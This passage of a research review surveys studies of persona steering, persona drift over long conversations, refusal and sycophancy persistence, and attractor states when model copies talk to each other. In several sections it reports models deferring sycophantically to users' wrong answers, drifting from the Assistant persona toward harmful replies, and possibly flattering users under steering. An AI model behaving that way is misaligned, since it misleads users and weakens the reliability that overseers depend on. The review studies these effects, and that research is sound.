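| Nothing | −0.25 | −0.31 |

Subtracting the average as the reference moved the replies in the wrong direction for every dislike, according to the original judge. For example, the larger model answered the question about cooking music with "Jazz Classics: Miles Davis, Bill Evans, or Chet Baker". For positive leanings, all three references moved the replies in the right direction. The finding about dislikes rests on only seven for the smaller model and eight for the larger one, but scores from two judges from other families supported it.

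The usual method for building a persona vector subtracts replies that suppress the trait, which corresponds to the safe choice in the first row. A store that subtracted the average of many other personas would correspond to the second row. Retrieving a persona defined by something it avoids, such as flattery, might then make the model flatter users, though nobody has tested this.

The personalisation system in *FleetPilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could have a similar weakness. It stores vectors for each user, finds the ones most relevant to a request with a separate text encoder, and adds their average to the model's activations as the model reads and writes. To build each vector, the system runs the model on the same past request and reply, once with the user's own history and once with another user's, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. Another user's history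 rarely expresses the opposite preference, so the vector may not capture whether the user liked or disliked something. But the system also keeps relevant text from the user's history in the prompt, and attention can recover that information from there. The vectors added a little to what the text provided. The system chose and filled in web functions correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best prompt without steering.

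### Retrieving a skill

*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) stores skills instead of facts or preferences. A language model attempted each training task 16 times in simulated settings such as a household and an online shop. The researchers then compared the model's hidden states between successful and failed attempts, or between the useful steps of a failed attempt and its repeated or invalid ones. For each new task, a text encoder finds the eight most similar past tasks. The method computes the main direction that separates the good states from the bad ones in those tasks, and adds it to the model's hidden states at every generated token. It sets no minimum similarity, so it uses the eight nearest tasks however different they are from the new one.

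This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3. Retrieving written instructions instead raised it slightly more, to 37.9, and using both raised it to 41.9. With two kinds of vector that stayed the same for every task, the model averaged only 31.9 and 22.8, so most of the benefit came from choosing a vector to suit the task.

A tendency such as not repeating a failed command is useful at almost every step, which may be why a constant steering vector can convey it but can't convey a fact such as a dog's name. But the vector can't change between stages of a task, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation. The lookup uses only the task description and happens before the model acts, so nothing the model does under steering can affect which vector is retrieved.

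### Keys and values that attention can look up

In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the fixed average by adding keys and values instead of a vector. They run a description such as "You are a warm, caring assistant" through the model in advance and save the keys and values for its tokens in a memory bank. Selected attention heads can then attend to the bank alongside the conversation, without the description appearing in the transcript. In the main version for Qwen3-30B-A3B, this happens at five of the 48 layers. Each token's query determines how much the head takes from each part of the bank, so the effect can vary with the question.

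This design is also the closest to a lookup that reinforces itself, because the query comes from the model's current, steered state and a closer match gives the bank more weight. If reading the bank moved later queries closer to its keys, retrieving the persona once could make later retrieval stronger. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens.

They did test whether a style survives pressure from the context. Before each conversation they inserted 8,000 to 24,000 tokens of assistant replies written in the opposite style, and a judge model then scored how well the target style persisted, from 1 to 10. The scores for the two hardest styles show how much the outcome depends on the model:

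| Style and model | Instruction in the prompt, 8,000 → 24,000 tokens | Memory bank, 8,000 → 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.35 → 1.68 |
| Anxious, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.59 → 4.88 | 6.23 → 6.27 |
| Dismissive, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.62 → 8.45 | 3.63 → 3.92 |
| Anxious, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.11 → 6.46 | 6.53 → 6.50 |

The bank stayed attached throughout. In Qwen, it held both styles better than the written instruction did, although the dismissive style barely appeared with either. In Llama, the instruction worked far better than the bank did for the dismissive style.

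In another test, the user asked for a new style partway through a conversation. The program updated the bank to match, but the earlier replies stayed in the transcript. The judge scored later replies by how much more they showed the new style than the old one. Qwen averaged 0.82 with the bank, 0.53 with an ordinary steering vector and 0.44 with a prompt. This comparison put the prompt at a disadvantage because its original instruction stayed unchanged. When Liu and colleagues added a new instruction for the change from dismissive to anxious in 24-turn conversations, the prompt scored 2.86 and the bank 2.48. The bank's replies also scored much lower for quality, at 3.98 out of 10 against 6.99 for the prompt's.

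So the old style did not generally keep the model from changing style when it was given a new bank and a direct request from the user. This does not show that the effect is reversible, because the program replaced one push with another instead of detaching the bank.

### Could a retrieved persona lock in?

None of these studies tests lock-in, because they measure replies only while the memory is available or after a different one has replaced it. With a gate like Jumle's, a retrieved persona would probably appear only on subjects that matched its keys. The retrieved vector might give the model the persona's general manner, but the persona's name and life story would need to be in text or in keys and values that attention can read. Jumle tested each memory alone, so a store with many memories could behave differently.

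A gated memory would make the missing experiment easy to run. The researcher could leave the gate open for several turns about music, then force it closed while the conversation is still about music. If the gate closed naturally because the subject changed, the change of subject could itself end the persona.

If the persona did remain, the key-value cache could be part of the reason. In a preliminary experiment on Qwen 3 32B, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) changed only the stored keys and values of the model's earlier replies, moving them by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. The persona of the next reply changed even though the words of the earlier replies stayed the same.

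## Persona drift and persistence in conversations without steering

A language model's persona can change during a long conversation even if nobody steers its activations. So when a persona persists after steering ends, researchers need to know how far the same model would have moved without steering, and how long the change would have lasted.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" and an instruction to be very happy. For each round, they replaced one copy's message with a test question, and a short program scored whether the other copy's answer still followed its prompt. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their prompts within eight rounds, and Llama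 2 also began to follow its partner's instructions. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention going to the system prompt held steady within each reply but dropped from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues suspected that this drop causes the drift, but they only observed the two together.

### A gauge of distance from the Assistant

That method works only for instructions that a program can check. The Assistant Axis, which runs from a model's average activation in role-play to its average in default replies, can score any reply. For each of the 275 characters, Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 replies (240 questions under five system prompts) and averaged only those that a judge model marked as fully in role. They score a new reply by projecting its average activation onto the axis, and a higher score means the reply is closer to the default Assistant.

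The axis seems to reflect a real feature of the models. Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the character averages vary most, without using the Assistant. At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis in all three models. In another test, the first turn gave the model a role and a harmless question, and the second turn asked for something harmful. The further the first reply was from the Assistant along the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

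The axis measures only how far a persona is from the Assistant, so very different characters can have the same score. For example, the angel and demon personas are at a similar distance, but the demon gave more harmful replies. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measurement scale, not as the one true Assistant direction.

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, and gave the three tested models no system prompt. The tested models drifted slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's range. They drifted much further in the therapy and philosophy conversations. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5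 played the user.

### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues then tested how well the user message just before a reply predicted the reply's position on the axis. They converted 15,000 messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and fitted a linear regression. The latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change in position from the previous reply.

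Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model close to the Assistant persona, while messages that disclosed distress, asked for a distinctive literary voice or pressed the model to describe its inner experience moved it away.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the persona's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. The measurements suggest this because they show the opposite of the pattern expected under the rule x′ = x + b, in which each message pushes the persona onward from its current position. Under that rule, the latest message would predict the change in position well, and the position itself would depend on all the pushes so far.

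The 10% figure is also consistent with a model that has no memory, because the change in position depends on both the previous message and the latest one. In such a model, if the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, the latest message would explain about 12% of the variance in the change.

However, a model with a long memory could produce the same pattern. Suppose x follows the forgetful rule x′ = 0.8x + b, where b is −1 at every turn of a therapy conversation and 0 at every turn of a coding conversation. After a dozen turns, x is near −5 in the first and at 0 in the second, and it hardly changes in either. The topic is clear from the latest message, so that message predicts x very well, even though most of its value built up over earlier turns.

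User messages also depend on the model's earlier replies. A user who receives a dreamy answer may write a dreamier question, so some of the apparent effect of the latest message may come from the model's own earlier drift. An experimenter could separate the two by sending the same request for a checklist after fourteen turns of therapy and after fourteen turns of coding, then comparing the replies. Lu and colleagues' simulated users each discussed a single topic, so their conversations don't provide this comparison.

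If human messages hold the persona in place, it should drift more without them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that a model with no human partner converges on whatever character its training reinforced most.

### Does one refusal lead to another?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how much each reply depends on the one before. They studied refusal, hallucination (giving false facts) and sycophancy (deferring to the user's opinion). They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns with each of three open models on each of six question sets, and used an automatic text check to mark whether each reply showed the behaviour being studied.

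They treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, behaviour present and behaviour absent, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model ought to refuse, the models refused 90% of the time right after a refusal and 33% of the time right after a reply that was not a refusal. The chance of staying in the same state was therefore 0.90 for refusals and 0.67 for non-refusals. These add up to 1.57, which is the trace of the chain's transition matrix. The trace would be 1 if the previous reply made no difference.

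The trace minus one equals the gap between the two chances of refusing, here 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57. In a two-state chain, a reply's influence is multiplied by this gap at every turn. The mean trace over all six sets was 1.31, so 0.31³, or 3%, of a reply's influence is left after three turns. For refusal, the mean trace was about 1.58, which leaves 0.58³, or about 20%.

Even if these numbers are taken at face value, the tendency fades, as in the rule x′ = 0.58x. Lock-in would require a trace of 2. Real conversations may have a somewhat longer memory than the chain allows, because replies two and three turns back still had a small influence of their own.

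The estimates may also be too high. Simhi and colleagues put questions with similar meanings next to each other to make the conversations coherent, so a model may refuse two in a row just because both deserve refusal. If a model with no memory refused 90% of questions about weapons and 30% of requests for rude jokes, and an experimenter asked equal numbers of each in long runs of one type, the trace would be about 1.38.

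The table compares the original question order with two checks. In one, Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions. In the other, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question after replies that showed the behaviour and after replies that didn't. The last column is the sum of the two chances of staying that they report.

| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
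|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Shuffling nearly eliminated the effect. Simhi and colleagues think this is because jumping between topics weakens the influence of earlier replies, but shuffling also separates the similar questions, which could also explain the drop.

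Keeping the question fixed is a better check, and it suggests that most of the persistence of refusal comes from similar questions. At a trace of 1.17, only about 0.5% of the influence would remain after three turns. Sycophancy fell less, so more of its persistence may be real. The comparison is rough because the last column covers one model and only the questions it was asked in both situations.

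Simhi and colleagues also looked for persistence inside the models. They averaged the hidden states at the start of replies that showed a given behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal but only 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across models and question sets, larger angles went with larger traces (correlation 0.78). When a model switched behaviour, its hidden state turned on average only 77% of the way from one average to the other. They describe this as a "geometric trap".

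But their shuffled conversations are evidence against a trap, because the traces fell almost to 1 while the angles stayed about as large as before. So two behaviours can be far apart in activation space with nothing stopping the model from moving between them.

### Drift towards a finite level

Many people expect drift to grow for as long as a conversation lasts. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities differ from those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation along with the original goal. They call this divergence D and describe its course by

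D′ = D + g(D) + η − δ

where D′ is the value at the next turn, g is the model's own tendency to drift or recover, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is positive when D is small and negative when D is large, D settles around a level D* at which the average change is zero. A reminder lowers that level.

In one test, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, a formal tone and a word limit) while the user asked for anecdotes and a chattier style. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal. In both tests, divergence stayed within a narrow range. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6 to 12%, and a judge's rating of how well they kept to their role and goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The drift sometimes resumed after a reminder.

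To estimate D*, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change at each turn:

D′ − D = a + bD, so D* = −a/b

For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. They interpret the negative b as a restoring force.

But b would also be negative if nothing pulled the model back and D were drawn at random around a fixed average at every turn. A high value would usually be followed by a lower one, so the fitted slope would be close to −1, and D would explain about half of the variance in the next change. Four of the six fitted slopes were between −0.96 and −1.25, and in two of those four cases D explained 49% of the variance. At b = −1, the equation becomes D′ = a plus noise, so the previous turn has no influence on D′.

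The fit for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders is inconsistent with a stable level. Its b was −2.44, so any deviation from D* would change sign and grow by 44% every turn. In Llama 3.1 70B, the fitted level rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

The results show that divergence didn't keep growing over these short conversations. They are weaker evidence about persona, because a model that only phrases things differently from GPT-4.1 would also have a steady divergence.

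### Reminding a model of its persona

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested reminders on an actual persona and on newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, and after every four turns a panel of judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire.

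The models drifted from the persona even though its description stayed in the system prompt throughout. Repeating the full description three times during the conversation, or whenever the ratings showed drift, lowered the rate of drift by 35 to 38%. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character lowered it by 22 to 27%. The largest reduction, 87%, came from a separate model that wrote specific instructions about which symptoms to show more or less. That model saw the judges' ratings for each symptom, so its instructions targeted the scores directly, and the portrayal itself may have improved less.

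Each reminder was in the context for a single reply and was then removed, like a steering vector switched on briefly. Any later benefit had to come through the reply written while the reminder was there. The ratings don't measure how long any such benefit lasted, because each rating covered two of the student's replies and a reminder applied to the first.

### A shift that comes early

Conversations with coding agents can run for thousands of steps. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of real coding sessions at various points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, and then discarded the copy to leave the original session undisturbed. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model in its usual Assistant manner says it has no preferences, but after a long session it may answer "Python" and explain why. A judge model scored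 the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the Assistant's manner.

The researchers gave 23 models the same recorded session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and compared their answers after it with their answers after meaningless filler of the same length. Seventeen models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 barely dropped. In later tests, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed.

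Across 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Shuffling the sessions or using sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect. The models therefore seem to respond to the kind of text in their context, and there is no sign that the shift builds up over time.

The size of the shift is uncertain. Over the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points, but five judges from different model families disagreed even about whether the scores went down or up. The models still described themselves as AI assistants. This may be why Lu and colleagues, who measured activations over much shorter conversations, found that coding kept models close to the Assistant.

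### Going back to the default persona

These studies have different implications for how quickly a model returns to the Assistant. If Lu and colleagues are right that the latest message matters most, one ordinary request should bring the Assistant back almost at once. By Simhi and colleagues' estimates, a behaviour could linger for a few turns.

Ding and colleagues tested two ways the models might return to behaving like the Assistant. The first was compaction, in which coding tools replace old text in a long session with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the shift changed by only 0.03 points on average. The second, a single inserted exchange of about 78 tokens, brought nearly all the models close to the top score. The exchange included the line "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which practically answers some of the test questions. The result shows that the models could still follow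 an instruction to behave like the Assistant, but not whether they would have returned to that behavior without one.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) comes closest to switching off the source of a persona. The study began by accident, when an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting by talking about Paul as if he were someone else. The program that ran the agent had sent Paul's description only at the start of the session. On later turns, the model received the conversation and the program's own system prompt, but not the description.

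Fraile Navarro reproduced this with and without the description. Between messages from the user, the program sent automatic "heartbeat" messages prompting the agent to check for tasks. When the description was present at every turn, the persona never failed in 20 sessions. Without it, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions by treating Paul as another person, not recognising the chat channel or replying with a heartbeat code. Fifteen heartbeats did no more damage than one. Restoring the description brought the persona back in all ten sessions tested, and in five out of five when the description disappeared and returned within one conversation.

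So Paul was mostly a forced equilibrium, held in place by the prompt, though the transcript could also sustain him for a while. If the last exchange before the description disappeared was a rich conversation with a person, Paul was still there at the next message in all 20 sessions. Two sessions with the same current prompt could therefore have different personas because of their histories. But Fraile Navarro tested only the next message or so, and didn't check whether Paul would survive a heartbeat after such an exchange.

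The program's own prompt, written for the default assistant, was also still in the context and gave the model some push back to Claude. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the default persona would attract the model by itself.

It does show that ordinary conversation can hide a change of persona. When the user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", 13 of 37 affected agents resumed a normal conversation. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that still had the description did. An experimenter who switches off a steering vector and sees normal replies could also wrongly conclude that the persona has gone or that it remains, so it is worth asking the model directly who it is.

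### When the pressure stops but the text remains

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measures how much a user's pressure still affects a model's answer after the user withdraws it. The user insists more and more strongly on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks the model to ignore that insistence and answer from its own knowledge. Shnaidman defines sycophancy hysteresis as the difference between the probability of the wrong answer at that point and its probability in a fresh conversation.

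In Qwen2.5-7B, on a set of difficult questions, the average probability of the wrong answer was 8% in a fresh conversation, 97% under pressure and 34% after a request to ignore the pressure. Across 14 combinations of seven models and two question sets, the request restored normal answers in only two, and a retraction by the user also restored them in only two. Deleting the pressure from the transcript restored normal answers in all 14, as expected, since only the transcript carries over between turns.

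In the five combinations that Shnaidman chose for their large residual effects, the average excess probability of the wrong answer was 0.46 with the full transcript. Deleting the strongest message reduced it to 0.41, deleting the two strongest reduced it to 0.28, and deleting all of them reduced it to 0.00. The effect depended on how much of the pressure was still in the context, as it would if the remaining messages kept influencing the model. A model that had flipped into a second stable state would have stayed there after the deletions.

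The transcripts contained both the user's claims and the model's own replies under pressure, and Shnaidman couldn't separate their effects. The model's own replies matter more for steering, because steering adds no false claims by the user.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's own actions can prolong the influence of earlier text after that text has left the context. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) studied agents finding their way through a maze and found that the quality of the first four steps in the context affected performance over the next 60, even when the agent could see only a short window of recent history and those four steps soon dropped out of it. Either the later steps passed the influence on, or a bad start left the agent in a worse part of the maze. A steered persona in a plain conversation would make a cleaner test, because there is no position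 in a maze that could prolong the effect of a bad start.

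## Long-run behaviour when models talk to models

When a person talks to a chatbot, the person keeps sending new messages, and the latest one predicts much of the model's persona. When two copies of a model talk to each other, only the fixed opening instructions come from outside, and nearly all later input is their own replies. If a model settles into some state without steering, such a conversation gives it time to get there. The conversation also consists of ordinary sampled text, unlike the soft-token loop that Jones computed.

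Two of the tests for lock-in apply directly to conversations between models. The first is to disturb the conversation and see whether it returns to its end state, and the second is to vary the opening and see whether the end state changes. Very different openings would lead to the same end state if there were a single attractor, but could lead to different ones under the same instructions if there were two or more.

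### A telephone game for language models

Psychologists have long passed stories along chains of people to see how the stories change. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did this with six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. Each model had to rephrase a text, continue it or write a new one inspired by it, and the next copy of the model received only the result. The researchers ran five chains of 50 steps from each of 20 starting texts. They scored every text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

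To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final = I + s × initial

If every further 50 steps followed the same line, the scores would approach I/(1 − s) whenever s is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call this point the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. Suppose I is 300 characters and s is 0.4 for text length, which puts the attractor at 500 characters. Texts that start at 100 and 1,000 characters would reach 340 and 700 after 50 steps, and 436 and 580 after 100.

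Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of any property and quickly fell to almost zero.

The slope s directly measures how much the end depends on the start. But a straight line has at most one resting point, so this method can't find two attractors. For example, the switch x′ = tanh(2x) has two stable states, but a line fitted to starts spread evenly between −2 and 2 has a slope of 0.72 and puts a single attractor at 0, the unstable point between them. In both Llama 3 models, positivity split into two groups over the generations, which a straight line can't represent.

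### Paraphrases that return every second round

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase their own output 15 times. The texts tended to alternate between two versions. For example, over three consecutive rounds, the wording about the filibuster in a sentence on the US Senate changed from "serves as a safeguard" to "acts as a protection" and then back to "safeguard".

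The researchers measured the edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the average from 1. Perfect alternation between two texts would score 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A single paraphrase typically had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, equivalent to a score of 0.32.

The task partly explains the cycle, because a paraphrase has to differ from the text before it, and a likely rewording of the second version is the first. When the instructions also required each text to differ from the one two rounds back, the cycle lengthened to three steps. The models also kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, and picking one at random instead weakened the cycle. Where a text ends up depends heavily on where it starts, because a paraphrase has to keep the meaning.

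To disturb the loop, Wang and colleagues also edited 5% of the text after every round. This lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when they substituted synonyms, 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words at random, and 0.62 when they swapped words. The alternation also persisted when they randomly changed the prompt or model between rounds. Higher temperatures made the texts differ more, but the alternation remained until the output became nonsense.

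They conclude that the attractor's pull is strong, but the edits continued throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a single perturbation. Each comparison also spans two rounds of edits. If the model kept all the edits, the score would fall by roughly 0.1, which is close to the drop for random insertions and deletions. Only the smaller drop for synonyms suggests that the model undid some of the changes.

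### How different models end a debate

Unlike the models in those chains, which saw only the latest text, a model in a conversation sees the whole exchange. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. One participant supported a proposal and the other opposed it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. Ko and Geiping used a separate, much smaller language model to turn each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for each topic so that the remaining differences would reflect the debaters more than the topic.

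To test whether each model has its own end point, they compared the final replies from debates between copies. For a model A, their basin separation score is

S = (average squared distance between A's end points and those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance between A's end points and their centre)

The scores for eight models ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can't be lower than 1. The average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. If B is the nearest other model, this gives

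S = 1 + (spread of B + squared distance between centres) / (spread of A)

Two models with identical end points would therefore score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Grouping the end points by model gave a silhouette score of only 0.066, so the groups overlap a great deal.

The controls are better evidence that the end points differ by model. The differences don't depend on the assigned roles, because the models still ended in different regions when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". The differences are also reproducible, because selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers ran them three times with different random seeds.

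But a model that wrote in its own style from the first reply would produce the same result without settling into anything. Ko and Geiping report that the debates start in a shared region and separate over time, which seems to count against this explanation. However, six of the eight models have exactly the same spread across topics at turn 1, so the turn 1 data point is probably the opening message they all received.

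If debates on different topics converged on one attractor, the spread between them should also shrink. By the last turn it had shrunk for three models and grown for five, but comparing with a shared opening message is a poor way to measure convergence. The debates were still moving away from their original topics at turn 20, so they may not have settled.

When different models were paired, some moved further from their usual end points than others. On a scale where 0 is a model's own usual end point and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended debates at 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano at 0.67, though GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner. Models paired with Claude Haiku also began commenting on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does.

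A different partner is a kind of disturbance, but it was present from the first turn to the last. In a forced equilibrium, we would expect the model to end partway towards its partner. To test for return, an experiment would introduce the new partner only after two copies had settled, remove it a few turns later, and check whether the copies went back to their usual end point.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

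The best-known end point of this kind comes from conversations between two copies of Claude, which Anthropic describes in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025). The copies received instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, they soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and later wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages that stood for silence.

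Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the experimenter recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same sequence. Anthropic gives the 90% figure only for the shift to discussing consciousness, but Ko and Geiping apply it to the whole sequence.

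Anthropic calls the end point an attractor and reports that it emerged without intentional training. Very different openings can lead to this state of bliss. In automated safety tests that gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations still reached it within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases.

The other result is that copies allowed to end the conversation at any time usually did so after about seven turns, when they had thanked each other but had not yet reached the spiritual stage. The copies therefore seem to reach bliss partly because they have to continue with nothing left to do.

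Ko and Geiping mention one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. This would resemble the switch x′ = tanh(2x), where a small deviation from zero grows towards a limit. But the opening instructions stay in the context, and an invitation to explore freely could keep pushing the conversation towards philosophy. The transcripts don't separate the two influences.

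### Do newer models still reach it?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview repeats the test with 200 conversations for each of several models. Of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, 32% ended in bliss, but none did from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended 66% and 57% of their conversations, respectively, by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies remained coherent but kept returning to their inability to finish.

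A newer study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), reports a different result for the 4.5 generation. It used 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

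Different definitions of bliss may explain much of the conflict over Sonnet 4.5. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself as the judge, had it assign each stretch of conversation to one of six phases, and counted the last two as bliss. One of those is "symbolic compression", which could include the bare emoji exchanges that Anthropic puts in a separate category. The instructions also differed, with Lopez-Sola and colleagues inviting the models to explore any direction "that calls to you".

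Bliss is therefore not unique to Claude, and Anthropic's figures suggest that a new version of a model can have a quite different end point. Some of these end points are hardly personas. For example, two copies that keep exchanging the same emoji are in a repetition loop, much like those that strong steering can cause.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the models reach bliss from different starting points. But most of their conversations opened with "Hello!", although the researchers cast the models as philosophers instead of AI agents in some. They opened three DeepSeek conversations with an arithmetic problem, which better tests whether the outcome depends on the starting point, but the sample is too small.

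### Interrupting a finished conversation

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also came closest to disturbing a settled conversation. They put a finished dialogue in a model's context and then asked it a survey question or made a harmful request. The models generally answered the surveys, so the dialogue did not trap them in spiritual language, but on average they rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive than they did without the dialogue. The models that had often given unsafe answers to harmful requests did so less often after the dialogue.

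These effects were not specific to bliss. Dialogues that did not end in bliss also raised most of the ratings, and an arithmetic dialogue made DeepSeek's answers safer too. The bliss and non-bliss dialogues came largely from different models, which makes them hard to compare.

Each trial ended with its question, so nobody saw whether the copies would have returned to bliss. To test this, an experimenter could interrupt two copies in that state with a few turns of arithmetic and then let them continue freely. If they returned to bliss, the old messages in the transcript might be responsible. The experimenter could check by deleting the spiritual messages, keeping the arithmetic, and seeing whether the copies still ended in bliss.

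### Similar texts and internal states

Text embeddings can't show whether a model's activations have returned to an earlier state, because a separate embedding model produces them from the finished words alone. Suppose one conversation ends with a folded-hands emoji after thirty turns about consciousness, and another ends with the same emoji after help with a spreadsheet. The two messages have identical embeddings, but the models' caches and likely next messages are very different. Jones's loop showed the same problem on a smaller scale, since its words repeated exactly but the underlying probabilities never did.

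Whether a conversation seems to have settled can also depend on the measure used. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the overlap in wording between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but embedding similarity stayed flat or fell in several cases.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) infers an attractor only from the similarity of different models' outputs. When prompted to keep attending to their own processing, GPT, Claude and Gemini models described subjective experiences. These descriptions were more alike across the three families than descriptions from the control conditions, and the paper takes this as a sign of "a nonobvious attractor dynamic". But the models received the same kind of prompt and probably learned from much of the same text, so their answers could be similar without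 any attractor.

A direct test would need access to the activations, which is possible with Qwen3 235B because its weights are public. That model reached bliss in the conversations that Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran. Researchers could record its residual stream at every turn, add a steering vector for a few turns once the conversation had settled, and measure whether both the activations and the text returned to their settled state.
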